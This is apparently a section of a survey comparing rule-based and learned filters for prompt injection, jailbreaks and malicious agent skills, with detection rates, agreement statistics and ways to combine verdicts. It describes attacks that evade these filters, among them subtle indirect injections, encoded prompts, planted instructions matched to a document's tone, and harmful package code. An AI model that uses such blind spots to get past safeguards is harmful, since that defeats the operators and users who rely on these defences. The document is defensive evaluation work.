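Written rules can miss most attacks whose wording nobody listed. Shire and Kim's detector, built from keywords and regular expressions, flagged only 3.5% of the attacks in their main test set, while their best classifier flagged nearly all of them. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), 75 hand-written regular expressions caught 14.1% of attacks, compared with about 96% for a learned filter. The regular expressions in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* caught 68.8% of attacks,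 but they also flagged 12.9% of harmless documents.

These rates differ so much partly because some attacks are worded more openly than others. Munirathinam ran the regular expressions in prompt-shield on 8,276 attacks from three academic benchmarks. They flagged 63.0% overall, with large differences between types of attack:

| Type of attack | Average share flagged | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | about 99% | 95.8–100% |
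| Explicit override of instructions | about 92% | 78.5–100% |
| Subtle indirect injection | about 37% | 11.7–75.4% |
| Requests for toxic text, framed as a task | 0% | 0% |

Exfiltration and override attacks usually contain text that a rule can match, such as a destination address or an order to disregard instructions. A subtle indirect injection gives rules little to match because it reads like an ordinary task inside a document. Learned filters may miss it too, as Prompt Guard 2's low recall on BIPIA showed, so both kinds of filter can easily miss the same attack, which is called a double fault.

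Munirathinam proposes seven further techniques, each borrowed from another field, to catch what the expressions miss. Four exist as software and three only as designs. The best-tested one is the word-by-word comparison with known attacks, which adapts an algorithm that biologists use to align protein sequences. It searches for the stretch of input that best matches a stored attack, adding 3 points for an identical word and 2 for a synonym from a hand-made group, and subtracting 1 for an unrelated word or a gap. It flags the input if the normalised score exceeds 0.6. The table shows what it added to the expressions:

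| Test set | Harmful inputs | Flagged by expressions alone | Flagged with alignment added | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 60 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| LLMail-Inject | 1,000 | 978 | 980 | no harmless inputs |
| AgentDojo | 35 | 17 | 18 | 3 |
| Munirathinam's synthetic documents | 30 | 24 | 30 | 0 |

The gain is largest on deepset, a collection of mostly reworded attacks, though the detector still missed 46 of the 60. There was little to gain on LLMail-Inject because most of its attacks use phrases that the expressions already covered.

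Another technique looks for a change of author within a document. It computes nine stylistic features, such as sentence length and the share of capital letters, for overlapping windows of 50 tokens, and flags the document if neighbouring windows differ too much. It also raised the count on the synthetic documents from 24 to 30, but Munirathinam had built those documents knowing what the detector measures. In a new set of 50 documents, 30 contained planted instructions that matched the tone of the surrounding text. The style detector alone caught none of these attacks and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. The style detector, the expressions and the alignment detector together caught 22 of the attacks. Munirathinam gives no figure for the expressions alone on these documents, so the improvement over the baseline is unknown.

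A third technique records near misses from each source. In one test, ten inputs from the same source scored 0.65, just below the threshold of 0.7, and passed. The system then lowered the threshold for that source and blocked an eleventh input that scored 0.63, while an input with the same score from another source passed. A classifier that scores every text separately would have passed all twelve inputs.

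One of Munirathinam's tests also included a learned filter, which flagged all 20 short override attacks. With that filter switched off, the remaining detectors blocked 14. The two sides therefore conflicted on six attacks. The sample is too small to give a general rate, but the test measures this kind of conflict directly.

### Encoded and disguised text

Some disguises swap a few characters, while others leave no recognisable word. Normalisation and decoding help a word list only against disguises its author anticipated. A classifier is similarly limited by the disguises in its training data.

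*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) compares ProtectAI's second classifier with a new one built on the same type of network. ProtectAI's classifier flagged all 300 disguised attacks, but the new one flagged 18.2% of them, apparently because its training data included no attacks of that kind. On two kinds of attack that its training data included, the new classifier flagged every attack and ProtectAI's flagged about 80%. Training data alone can therefore make two similar networks classify most attacks of a given kind differently.

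Lightly disguising an attack does not always help it get past a classifier. Shire and Kim tested 405 attacks containing look-alike letters, invisible characters or digits in place of letters. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 90.6% of them and 85.8% of the attacks in the main test set. The two sets contain different mixtures of attacks, so the disguises may not explain the higher rate, but they clearly didn't defeat the classifier. Encodings that replace every word are harder to detect, because the encoded text may not resemble anything in a classifier's training data.

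### Broken-Token: counting characters per token

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, describe a filter for such encodings that needs neither a decoder nor a classifier. It divides the length of a prompt *p* by the number of tokens it becomes:

CPT(*p*) = (characters in *p*) / (tokens in *p*).

With *τ* for the cut-off, the rule is:

flag if CPT(*p*) < *τ*; otherwise pass.

The method relies on byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a tokeniser's vocabulary. It starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. Encoded text contains few of the merged strings, so the tokeniser splits it into short pieces.

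Zychlinski and Kainan illustrate this with a 613-character passage of English, which GPT-4o's tokeniser splits into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. A cipher that shifts each letter three places in the alphabet leaves the length unchanged but raises the count to 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The cut-off for this tokeniser is 2.92 characters per token, so the rule passes the original and flags the ciphered version.

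To test the method, Zychlinski and Kainan took 19,816 English prompts from seven public collections and encoded each in five ways: binary, Base64, a letter-shift cipher, reversed text and digits in place of letters. They then chose the best cut-off for each of four tokenisers:

| Tokeniser | Cut-off | Accuracy, all encodings together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% |
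| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% |

The cut-offs were chosen on the same prompts used to measure accuracy, so the results are somewhat optimistic. The effect is probably small, because there was only one number to fit and there were about 120,000 prompts. A larger concern is that the test contained about five encoded prompts for every ordinary one, whereas encoded prompts are rare in most applications.

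Zychlinski and Kainan tested five encodings separately, and with the Qwen 3 tokeniser, accuracy was 99.6% for four of them. Each of these tests used the same ordinary prompts and an equal number of encoded ones, so the identical results suggest that most of the errors were ordinary prompts wrongly flagged as encoded. That would be about 160 false alarms, an estimated false-positive rate of 0.8%. The same calculation gives 0.8% for GPT-4o, 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3. If one input in a thousand were encoded, a false-positive rate of 0.8% would produce about eight false alarms for each correct detection.

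Even a correct detection shows only that the text is encoded. The test used ordinary prompts, and the rule would flag a harmless encoded recipe as readily as an encoded attack. It could also flag pasted image files, serial numbers or cryptographic hashes, since these contain few common strings, and it might flag chess moves and gene sequences too.

The rule also wrongly flags Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan's remedy is to run a second tokeniser, from GPT-2, which learned mainly from English. It often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens, each of which decodes to at least one character when decoded alone. They compute

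*r*(*p*) = (sum of the lengths of the separately decoded tokens) / (characters in *p*).

For English and the five encodings, *r* is 1. A three-character Chinese greeting becomes six tokens, so its *r* is at least 2. When *r* is above 1, the text uses another script, and a low number of characters per token is no longer a sign of encoding. This check does not help with Latin-alphabet languages that were rare in the tokeniser's training data, because their *r* can also be 1. Zychlinski and Kainan did not test disguised text in Chinese or Arabic.

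An attacker can also place a short encoded passage inside ordinary prose, and the prose raises the average for the whole prompt. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore apply the rule to a sliding window of, say, five tokens. They report that the rule works on texts as short as about three tokens, but they only illustrate the sliding window and don't give its error rate. Checking hundreds of small windows in each document would probably increase false alarms, since a single product code could fill a window.

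Like the perplexity heuristics, Broken-Token counts as rule-based here. It should conflict with a learned filter in both directions, because it can flag an encoded attack that the classifier cannot decode but will pass almost any attack in plain English. Zychlinski and Kainan found that it separated encoded from ordinary prompts more clearly than perplexity did, but they did not compare it with a trained classifier, so they provide no conflict rate. Broken-Token also needs much less computation than perplexity, since an application has to tokenise the prompt anyway.

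### Long texts, other languages and exact formats

A regular expression can match an attack near the end of a long document, in text that a classifier never processes, but rule-based filters may also have length limits. Munirathinam's style detector ignores inputs under 100 tokens, which excludes nearly all the tool responses in one of the three benchmarks, where the median response is about 20 tokens long. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, describes rules that check only samples from the beginning, middle and end of a long tool output. A classifier that scans the whole output in segments would cover more of it.

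Learned filters are often better at catching attacks in languages other than English. A list of English attack phrases does not match their Portuguese translations, but a multilingual classifier may have learned to treat sentences with the same meaning as similar across languages. Munirathinam says regular expressions are known to be weak against non-English attacks. The classifier's advantage depends on its training, and many tests don't measure it. For example, Shire and Kim used only English. A rule-based filter can also flag a foreign-language attack for the wrong reason. Without the GPT-2 check, Broken-Token would do this with a harmful request in Chinese.

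Rule-based filters are better suited to catching keys and card numbers. Most payment card numbers satisfy a checksum called the Luhn formula. To check a number, the filter doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10. About nine in ten random numbers fail, so the test rules out most order numbers and phone numbers that happen to have the right length. A text classifier receives the number as a series of tokens and would have to learn this arithmetic from examples.

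Zhao and colleagues use fixed patterns to mask several common types of access key in tool outputs, as well as passwords that follow a label and an equals sign. These patterns would miss a sentence such as "The password is the name of the office cat, all lower case." A learned filter that checks whether text discloses a password could flag it. Both filters would have the same policy, but each would catch secrets that the other misses.

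### Harms outside a filter's categories

Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues tested two learned filters with different targets. ProtectAI v1 is a classifier trained on prompt injections. NeMoGuard, in the version they used, detects jailbreaks by converting a prompt into a vector and passing it to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, report these refusal rates:

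| Test set | Type of attack | ProtectAI v1 | NeMoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | harmful requests | 0.58% | 85.58% |
| DAN | jailbreak prompts collected online | 73.67% | 96.44% |
| SafeGuard | prompt injections | 40.79% | 21.27% |

Of AdvBench's 520 prompts, ProtectAI v1 refused 3 and NeMoGuard refused 445, so they disagreed on at least 442, or 85%. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute ProtectAI's result to its training, since AdvBench lacks the patterns typical of prompt injection. Both filters are learned, so this is not a conflict between a rule-based and a learned filter, but it shows that two filters can disagree because they have different targets. A word list of dangerous topics would probably also block many of the prompts that NeMoGuard refused.

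The other two results for NeMoGuard are less reliable. Its training data included the DAN collection, which Abouzaid and colleagues list at 1,405 prompts in both the training data and their test. The 96.44% result is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects new jailbreaks. In their discussion, they suggest only that the training data contained jailbreaks with a similar structure.

NeMoGuard's refusal rate of 21.27% on SafeGuard would mean low recall, but the paper's discussion describes its recall on that set as high and its precision as low. The same row of the table gives an accuracy of 45.22% and an F1 of 47.62%. If F1 refers to the attack class, as ProtectAI's row indicates, these values imply that correctly flagged attacks make up about 25% of all prompts in the set. With a recall of 21.27%, there would have to be more attacks than prompts, which is impossible. ProtectAI's row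 implies that about 30% of the prompts are attacks, which would put NeMoGuard's recall near 82%, consistent with the discussion. The refusal rate and the attack success rate (78.73%) may have been swapped. The table is therefore poor evidence that ProtectAI v1 catches more injections than NeMoGuard, although the AdvBench comparison does not depend on this row.

Other measurements also show that what a filter catches depends on what it was built to detect. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tests Llama Prompt Guard 2 on three collections of unsafe prompts. The larger version's F1 ranged from 8.5% to 41.2%, which is expected of a filter built to detect attempts to override instructions. Llama Guard 3 1B, which is built to detect unsafe content, flagged 42.0% of the injections in Shire and Kim's main test.

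Rules are also written to catch particular kinds of harm. Munirathinam's regular expressions, which were built for prompt injection, did worse than chance on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. They flagged 44 of 176 harmful tasks and 56 of 176 harmless ones.

Guard models for unsafe content also differ from one another. According to *TRACE* (2026), Google's ShieldGemma covers four categories: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate, and harassment. A request for help with tax fraud may fit none of them. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that performance varied widely between categories even within the same guard model, and that precision was generally higher than recall. An operator who adds a word list for a category the model covers poorly may therefore catch inputs that a good general model misses.

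### Ordinary text that leads to a forbidden tool call

An agent can take a harmful action even if the text that prompted it contains nothing suspicious. Zhao and colleagues studied this with OpenClaw, an agent they connected to a shell, email, group chats and a cryptocurrency wallet. They ran 169 attacks with each of five language models, trying, for example, to get the agent to send private emails to an outsider or switch off a firewall. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

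Their defence checks text and actions separately. Before the model receives a prompt, the first layer uses fixed patterns to check it for signs of injection, such as attempts to override instructions or impersonate an administrator. This layer does not decide whether the agent may use a tool. The second layer runs after the model proposes a tool call but before the call takes effect. It examines the tool, its arguments, any files and destinations, and what the agent did earlier in the session, then allows the call, sends it to a person for review or blocks it. If several rules apply, the layer uses the strictest verdict.

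The second layer can use information that was not in the prompt. It may allow a command that lists the files in a folder but not one that reads a private key with the same tool. If the agent has already opened a sensitive file, the rules can require review before it uses any tool that could send data elsewhere.

In four of the attacks, the user asked the agent to use a public code repository that contained harmful code. The code ran when the agent loaded the package, so the prompt did not need to contain suspicious instructions. All four attacks succeeded against four of the models, and two succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6.

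With both layers in place, none of the 169 attacks succeeded against the agent running GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 27.2% without them. This result is specific to the benchmark, because Zhao and colleagues wrote seven of the rules for the resources that its attacks target. They also report only the combined effect of the two layers, so it isn't clear how much the text patterns contributed. In a separate test on harmless tasks, the defence sent 8 of 899 tool calls to review and blocked 1, but the custom rules didn't cover many of the tools in those tasks.

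Both layers consist of fixed rules, so *LivePI* does not measure how often a learned filter would disagree. A conflict could arise if an operator forbade sending documents outside the company and gave both filters the same proposed call. Suppose the request was:

> Please send the signed lease to the landlord.

A learned filter might pass a call that looks like an ordinary errand, while a fixed rule would deny it because the recipient's address is outside the company. The denial is correct under that policy, however polite the request. The call can look identical whether the request came from the user or from a planted email, so an operator who wants to allow such errands only from the user needs to know where the request originated.

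Munirathinam's honeypot technique uses a simpler rule on actions. The operator gives the agent a few fake tools that no legitimate task requires and treats any attempt to call one as an attack. A model could also call a fake tool by mistake, though Munirathinam describes any such call as certain evidence of an attack. So far only software tests support the technique, and it has not been measured on a collection of attacks.

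A fixed rule on tool calls does not help if the harmful action is one the agent is supposed to perform. Vissers's post *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails*, published by the security company Blue41 on a KU Leuven web address, describes an assistant that sorted incoming email by its user's rules. An attacker added to an email an innocent-looking remark that supplied labels for the message. The assistant used those labels to choose a rule, so the attacker could influence where the email went.

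Vissers argues that a text filter would pass the remark because it doesn't resemble a command, but does not report testing one. Blue41 also sells software that monitors agents' behaviour as an alternative to text filters. Still, the difficulty is real, because routing email was the assistant's job and a list of forbidden tools would have allowed the action too. A fixed rule to ignore labels that came from the body of an email could have stopped it, but only if somebody had anticipated that route.

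## How often the filters disagree in published measurements

Most tests report each filter's recall and false-positive rate separately. Measuring how often two filters disagree requires both filters' decisions on every input, which few papers publish. In one that does, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran CASCADE's standalone rule engine and its layered pipeline on the same 5,000 texts and released every decision.

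### CASCADE's rule engine and pipeline on 5,000 texts

The collection contains 3,479 malicious and 1,521 benign texts. To compare meanings, the pipeline measures each text against a fixed set of reference texts, most of them labelled benign or malicious. If a referral to a person counts as a flag, the published counts give these joint outcomes:

| Outcome | Malicious | Benign | All |
|---|---|---|---|
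| Both flag | 2,074 | 35 | 2,109 |
| Only the rule engine flags | 50 | 57 | 107 |
| Only the pipeline flags | 1,223 | 143 | 1,366 |
| Neither flags | 132 | 1,286 | 1,418 |

The rule engine and the pipeline disagree on 1,473 texts, or 29.5%. They disagree on 36.6% of malicious texts and 13.1% of benign ones. The pipeline is right in 96% of the conflicts over malicious texts, but the rule engine is right in 143 of the 200 conflicts over benign texts. Both are wrong on another 167 texts, passing 132 malicious ones and flagging 35 benign ones.

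How often the filters conflict on malicious texts depends heavily on the type of attack. The rule engine caught 52.5% of the attacks labeled semantic in the collection and the pipeline caught 92.8%, so they must conflict on at least 40% of them. For data exfiltration, the rates were 91.5% and 96.7%, so the minimum is 5%.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also read eight randomly chosen texts from the 143 labeled benign that only the pipeline flagged. Four were ordinary requests, such as one about how to repair a cracked pipe. Another asked for software to hijack a vehicle's controls, so the pipeline was right to flag it despite its incorrect label.

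The pipeline contains its own rule module, so this comparison does not purely set rules against a classifier. That module flags 3,707 texts, while the standalone engine flags 2,216. The two sets of rules, which come from the same project, must therefore disagree on at least 1,491 texts (29.8%), slightly more than the engine and the whole pipeline do.

### What five common measures leave out

Let *a* be the number of inputs that both filters flag, *b* the number that only the rule-based filter flags, *c* the number that only the other filter flags, *d* the number that neither flags, and *n* the total. The simplest measure is

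disagreement rate = (*b* + *c*) / *n*.

The overall disagreement rate doesn't depend on which filter is right, or on whether the conflicts fall on harmful or harmless inputs. For example, the pipeline's final verdict and its rule module disagree on 28.4% of the texts, almost the same rate as above, but on 57.7% of the benign texts and only 15.7% of the malicious ones. This is because the later stages mostly clear the module's false alarms.

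**Cohen's kappa** corrects for the agreement that two filters would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ = (*a* + *d*) / *n* is the observed agreement, and

*p*ₑ = [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*) + (*c* + *d*)(*b* + *d*)] / *n*²

is the agreement to expect if each filter flagged the same number of inputs as before but chose them at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For the rule engine and the pipeline, *p*ₒ is 0.705 and *p*ₑ is 0.478, so kappa is about 0.44.

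Mixing malicious and benign texts raises that figure considerably. Both filters flag malicious texts more often than benign ones, which by itself makes their verdicts agree more often than chance would predict. Kappa is only 0.09 within the malicious texts and 0.20 within the benign texts. Knowing that the rule engine missed an attack is therefore little help in predicting whether the pipeline missed it too.

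Kappa also behaves oddly when nearly every input gets the same verdict. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) reports Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, for five judges who sorted prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge. On one set of 473 prompts, the majority answer was "code" every time, but kappa was −0.001. On another set of 320, all five judges answered "code" every time, and the reported kappa is 1.000, although the formula gives 0/0. Reports of kappa should include the four counts.

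**The Q statistic** measures whether two filters tend to be right on the same inputs. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, define it on right and wrong answers instead of flags and passes. With *N*₁₁ for the inputs both get right, *N*₀₀ for those both get wrong, and *N*₁₀ and *N*₀₁ for those only one gets right,

*Q* = (*N*₁₁*N*₀₀ − *N*₁₀*N*₀₁) / (*N*₁₁*N*₀₀ + *N*₁₀*N*₀₁).

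Q runs from −1 to 1, with an expected value of 0 for independent filters. The rule engine and the pipeline are both right on 3,360 texts and both wrong on 167. Only the rule engine is right on 193, and only the pipeline is right on 1,280. These counts give a Q of about 0.39. Applying the same formula to flags and passes gives 0.91, so a published Q is hard to interpret unless the paper states which table it used.

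Q can also reach 1 when the filters often disagree. Suppose one filter correctly flags 100 attacks, a second flags those 100 and 900 more, and some attacks get past both. The first filter catches nothing that the second misses, so one of the two conflict cells is empty and Q is 1, even though the filters disagree on 900 attacks.

Kappa can lead to a similar mistake, because the pairwise formula that Kuncheva and Whitaker print has a different denominator from Cohen's. On CASCADE's flag-and-pass counts, it would give 0.50 instead of 0.44.

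**The double-fault rate** is the share of inputs that both filters get wrong:

double-fault rate = *N*₀₀ / *n*.

For CASCADE, both filters were wrong on 167 of 5,000 inputs (3.3%), with 132 shared misses and 35 shared false alarms. If their errors were independent within each class, the expected counts would be about 71 and 11. The 3.3% rate also combines missed attacks with false alarms, which are rarely equally harmful to an operator.

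**McNemar's test** checks whether one kind of conflict is more common than the other, by more than chance would explain:

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

If both kinds of conflict were equally likely, the test would give a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. It gives 36.1 for the benign conflicts (57 and 143) and about 1,079 for the malicious ones (50 and 1,223). Both values overstate the evidence somewhat, because the test assumes independent inputs and many of CASCADE's texts are copies of one another inside templates.

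McNemar's test ignores every input on which the filters agree. It also gives a value near zero when each filter flags 100 inputs that the other passes, even though that makes 200 conflicts. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports the opposite case for two classifiers that judged models' written reasoning rather than inputs. In one category, almost all the disagreement came from one classifier being stricter, with 883 conflicts in one direction and 2 in the other, which gave a χ² of 877.0 and a kappa of 0.06.

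None of these measures predicts well how much two filters would gain from being used together. Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 teams of three classifiers on a set of medical data and compared ten measures with how much a majority vote improved on the team's best member. The rank correlations were weak, at most 0.38 in absolute value. In simulated teams, where every pair was about equally dependent, the correlations were above 0.9, so the weak result may partly reflect how much dependence varies between pairs of real classifiers. The teams had only three members and none were rule-based, but the result is a good reason not to treat a high disagreement rate as a benefit in itself.

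### The Common Crawl audit

The audit by Stranisci and colleagues covers more systems: two word lists, two learned filters and three guard models. It used web sentences chosen because they mention people's gender or region of origin. These sentences are quite unlike what users type into an assistant.

The table gives kappa for one word list, Shutterstock's sexual vocabulary, and the three guard models:

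| | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 0.249 | 0.498 | 0.504 |
| Llama Guard 3 | | 0.340 | 0.301 |
| MD-Judge | | | 0.604 |

The list agrees with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard better than Llama Guard 3 does, even though the list does not use context and Llama Guard 3 is a language model about the same size as the other two. The slur list, Hatebase, agrees only weakly with every guard model, but so do the two learned filters, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT. It is therefore hard to predict how often two systems will disagree just from knowing that one is rule-based and the other is learned.

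Stranisci and colleagues attribute Llama Guard's different behaviour to its categories, which come from Meta's usage policy. The other two guard models use broader lists of harms. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in their training data, and the audit doesn't separate the two causes.

The kappa values may depend on how the sentences were sampled. The analysis combines sentences that at least one of the four non-guard filters flagged with sentences that none of them flagged. Kappa changes with the proportions of the two groups, as it does with CASCADE's malicious and benign texts. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard have a kappa of 0.604 on the combined set and 0.651 on the flagged sentences alone. The published group sizes, 72,659 and 257,210, add up to more than the stated total of 308,308, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

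The 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters flagged are a direct record of disagreement in one direction. Each guard model called between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe, which is 1.5% to 4.2%. Their most common reasons were:

| Guard model | Most common categories among its unsafe verdicts |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | intellectual property 34.7%, privacy 33.9%, indiscriminate weapons 6.7% |
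| MD-Judge | representation and toxicity 75.1%, socioeconomic harms 11.8%, information and safety 9.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | illegal acts without violence 24.0%, sensitive political subjects 22.8%, sexual material 19.7% |

Most of Llama Guard's verdicts are not conflicts, because they concern copyright or privacy violations, which no word list or classifier in the audit was built to find. MD-Judge's verdicts are closer to conflicts, because it put 2,948 of the sentences in the category of representation and toxicity, which Hatebase, Dolma and HateBERT also target. But the audit's word lists and both of its learned filters passed these sentences, so the disagreement is not simply between rule-based and learned filters.

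Human judgement doesn't settle which side was right. The two linguistics students would have kept about nine in ten of the flagged sentences in their sample. They gave practical information as a reason to keep 76 sentences and political viewpoints as a reason to keep 54. They marked 35 sentences for removal as soft invitations to risky behaviour, including an advertisement for cannabis sweets. The word lists and learned filters all passed the advertisement, while Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge classified it as unsafe and Qwen3Guard classified it as controversial.

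The students agreed on 85% of judgements, but their kappa was only 0.46. If both wanted to remove the same share of sentences, that share would be about one in six.

### Scanners for agent skills

The largest recent comparisons are of scanners for agent skills. A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads into its input when a task needs it. Public registries offer tens of thousands of skills and often run several scanners on each. A skill is much longer than a typical prompt, but scanning it is similar to filtering a prompt because its instructions are ordinary language that a model may follow.

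Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 skills with their own set of regular expressions and keywords and with LLM-Guard, an open-source library. They ran ten LLM-Guard checks and counted a skill as flagged if any check fired. Some of these checks use trained classifiers, such as the one for prompt injection, while others match banned strings or regular expressions, so this isn't a pure comparison of rule-based and learned filters either.

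Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, published verdicts on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent. Their static scanner looks for patterns in code and text. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines static checks with a language model that judges what the skill's instructions allow an agent to do. The table sets both comparisons beside CASCADE, with the disagreement rate and kappa worked out from the counts where the papers don't give them:

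| | Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş | Liu and colleagues | Koc and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based side | rule engine | pattern scanner | static scanner |
| Other side | layered pipeline | LLM-Guard | SkillSpector |
| Both flag | 2,109 | 128 | 3,511 |
| Only the rule-based side | 107 | 11,575 | 923 |
| Only the other side | 1,366 | 1,144 | 29,345 |
| Neither | 1,418 | 18,285 | 33,674 |
| Disagreement rate | 29.5% | 40.9% | 44.9% |
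| Kappa | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.08 |

The pattern scanner and LLM-Guard flagged 128 of the same skills, far fewer than the 478 or so expected if their flags were independent. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tools are largely complementary, with patterns covering code and LLM-Guard covering meaning and disguised text.

If the tools are complementary, each should find real problems, but the evidence for that is mixed. A language model reviewed every skill that either tool had flagged, and the study counts 8,126 of them as vulnerable. LLM-Guard flagged only 1,272 skills, so it can have caught at most 16% of the vulnerable ones. Yet the paper reports a recall of 92.3% after adjusting LLM-Guard's thresholds on 100 skills. Either those 100 skills were unrepresentative or the recall refers to something narrower. The pattern scanner's rules, by contrast, are deliberately broad, and nearly three in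 ten of its flags in a hand-labelled sample were false alarms.

SkillSpector flagged far more skills than the static scanner (48.7% of all skills, against 6.6%), including 79% of those the static scanner flagged. Koc and colleagues stress how rarely their scanners flag the same skills, and a kappa of 0.08 seems to support them, but kappa is low mainly because the two flag rates are so far apart. At those rates, it could not exceed about 0.14 even if SkillSpector had flagged everything the static scanner did.

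SkillSpector's flags are also advisories about risk, not findings of malice, so a well-documented tool that needs access to someone's files can deserve one. Many of the 29,345 skills that only SkillSpector flagged may therefore involve no conflict over the same policy. The data cannot show which scanner was right, because the registry's final verdicts come from a language model that read the scanners' results.

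Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, supply some of the missing human judgements for the same registry. The three scanners they compared, one based on a language model, one static and one that collects antivirus results, split on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, or 38.2%. Two people with security experience then labelled 180 skills without seeing any scanner's verdict. After weighting, the results describe a pool of 276 skills:

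| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 18.7% |
| Static | 21.7% | 4.6% |
| VirusTotal (antivirus results) | 25.1% | 15.5% |

These rates imply that the language model and the static scanner conflict on at least 39% of the skills that the human reviewers flagged and at least 14% of the others. The reviewers would also have flagged 24.2% of the skills that none of the three scanners flagged. They flagged anything that warranted a person's attention, which is a lower bar than malice, so not all of these misses are attacks. The pool is small and contains only skills whose exact files Xiong and Zhang could recover.

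Comparing the reasons scanners give can make their disagreement look larger than it is. In *Skill or Threat?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three scanners on 317 skills known to be malicious. One of them, Caterpillar, used only built-in patterns. The researchers sorted each finding by attack mechanism, then measured the overlap between two scanners as the number of mechanisms both reported divided by the number either reported. The average overlap was 0.056 for Caterpillar and SkillSpector and 0.171 for Caterpillar and Cisco's scanner.

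In one skill, though, Caterpillar and Cisco's scanner both flagged the same command, which downloads a script and runs it. Caterpillar's finding counted as code execution and Cisco's as tampering with dependencies, so the overlap was zero. An operator deciding only whether to block the skill would have seen the two scanners agree. Low overlap between categories is therefore weak evidence that verdicts conflict.

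### What separate rates can still establish

All of these record-level comparisons date from 2026. Only CASCADE's covers thousands of prompt-like texts, with both filters' verdicts and a label for each text. Munirathinam's direct test of rules against a classifier is far smaller, with six conflicts on 20 attacks. For most other filters, one can only calculate upper and lower bounds on the conflict rate.

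The range of possible disagreement is narrow when one filter catches nearly every attack. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, regular expressions caught 68.8% of attacks, and a language model trained for the task recognised 99.4% of malicious instructions. If both rates refer to the same attacks, the two filters disagree on between 30.6% and 31.8% of them.

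*The Mirror Design Pattern* reports that its regular expressions caught only 14.1% of attacks and its learned filter about 96%, which implies far more conflict, on between 82% and 90% of attacks. This range is less certain, because the expressions probably ran on a different or larger set than the learned filter. The test set has 248 attacks, of which 14.1% is 35, and 35 correct flags can't produce the expressions' reported precision of 99.2% with any whole number of false alarms. If the sets did differ, the range can't be calculated from these two rates.

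## What happens when conflicting verdicts are combined

An application can do only one thing with an input, so it needs a way to turn two verdicts into one. Boiten (2015), in *Diversity and Adjudication*, calls this step adjudication. Boiten's subject is software that runs several programs in parallel, all written to the same specification, as protection against a fault in any one of them. Three programs can settle a difference by majority vote. Two can't, because every conflict between them is a tie, so a developer has to decide in advance how to break it. There are at least five ways to do so:

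| Method | What happens in a conflict |
|---|---|
| Block if either filter flags | the application blocks the input |
| Block only if both flag | the application passes the input |
| Rules first, classifier on the rest | a rule's flag is final, and the classifier decides on everything the rules pass |
| Referral | a person or a slower model decides |
| Rules as features | a trained model weighs the rule matches, sometimes with other evidence |

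### Blocking on one flag or on two

Blocking an input when either filter flags it stops every attack that at least one filter catches, but also blocks every harmless input that either filter flags by mistake. Blocking only when both filters flag it avoids the false alarms that only one filter raises, but lets through the attacks that only one filter catches.

Let *r*₁ and *f*₁ be the recall and false-positive rate of the rule-based filter, and *r*₂ and *f*₂ those of the learned filter. If the filters' errors are independent, both among harmful inputs and among harmless ones, the combined rates are:

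| Method | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either flags | 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) | 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) |
| Both flag | *r*₁*r*₂ | *f*₁*f*₂ |

For the two invented filters from earlier, with recalls of 60% and 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% each, blocking when either filter flags an input gives a recall of 96% and a false-positive rate of 9.75%. Blocking only when both flag it gives a recall of 54% and a false-positive rate of 0.25%.

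The counts that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş published for CASCADE's rule engine and pipeline make it possible to test these formulas. With referrals counted as flags, the results are:

| Method | Recall, predicted | Recall, counted | False positives, predicted | False positives, counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine alone | – | 61.1% | – | 6.0% |
| Pipeline alone | – | 94.8% | – | 11.7% |
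| Either flags | 98.0% | 96.2% | 17.0% | 15.5% |
| Both flag | 57.9% | 59.6% | 0.7% | 2.3% |

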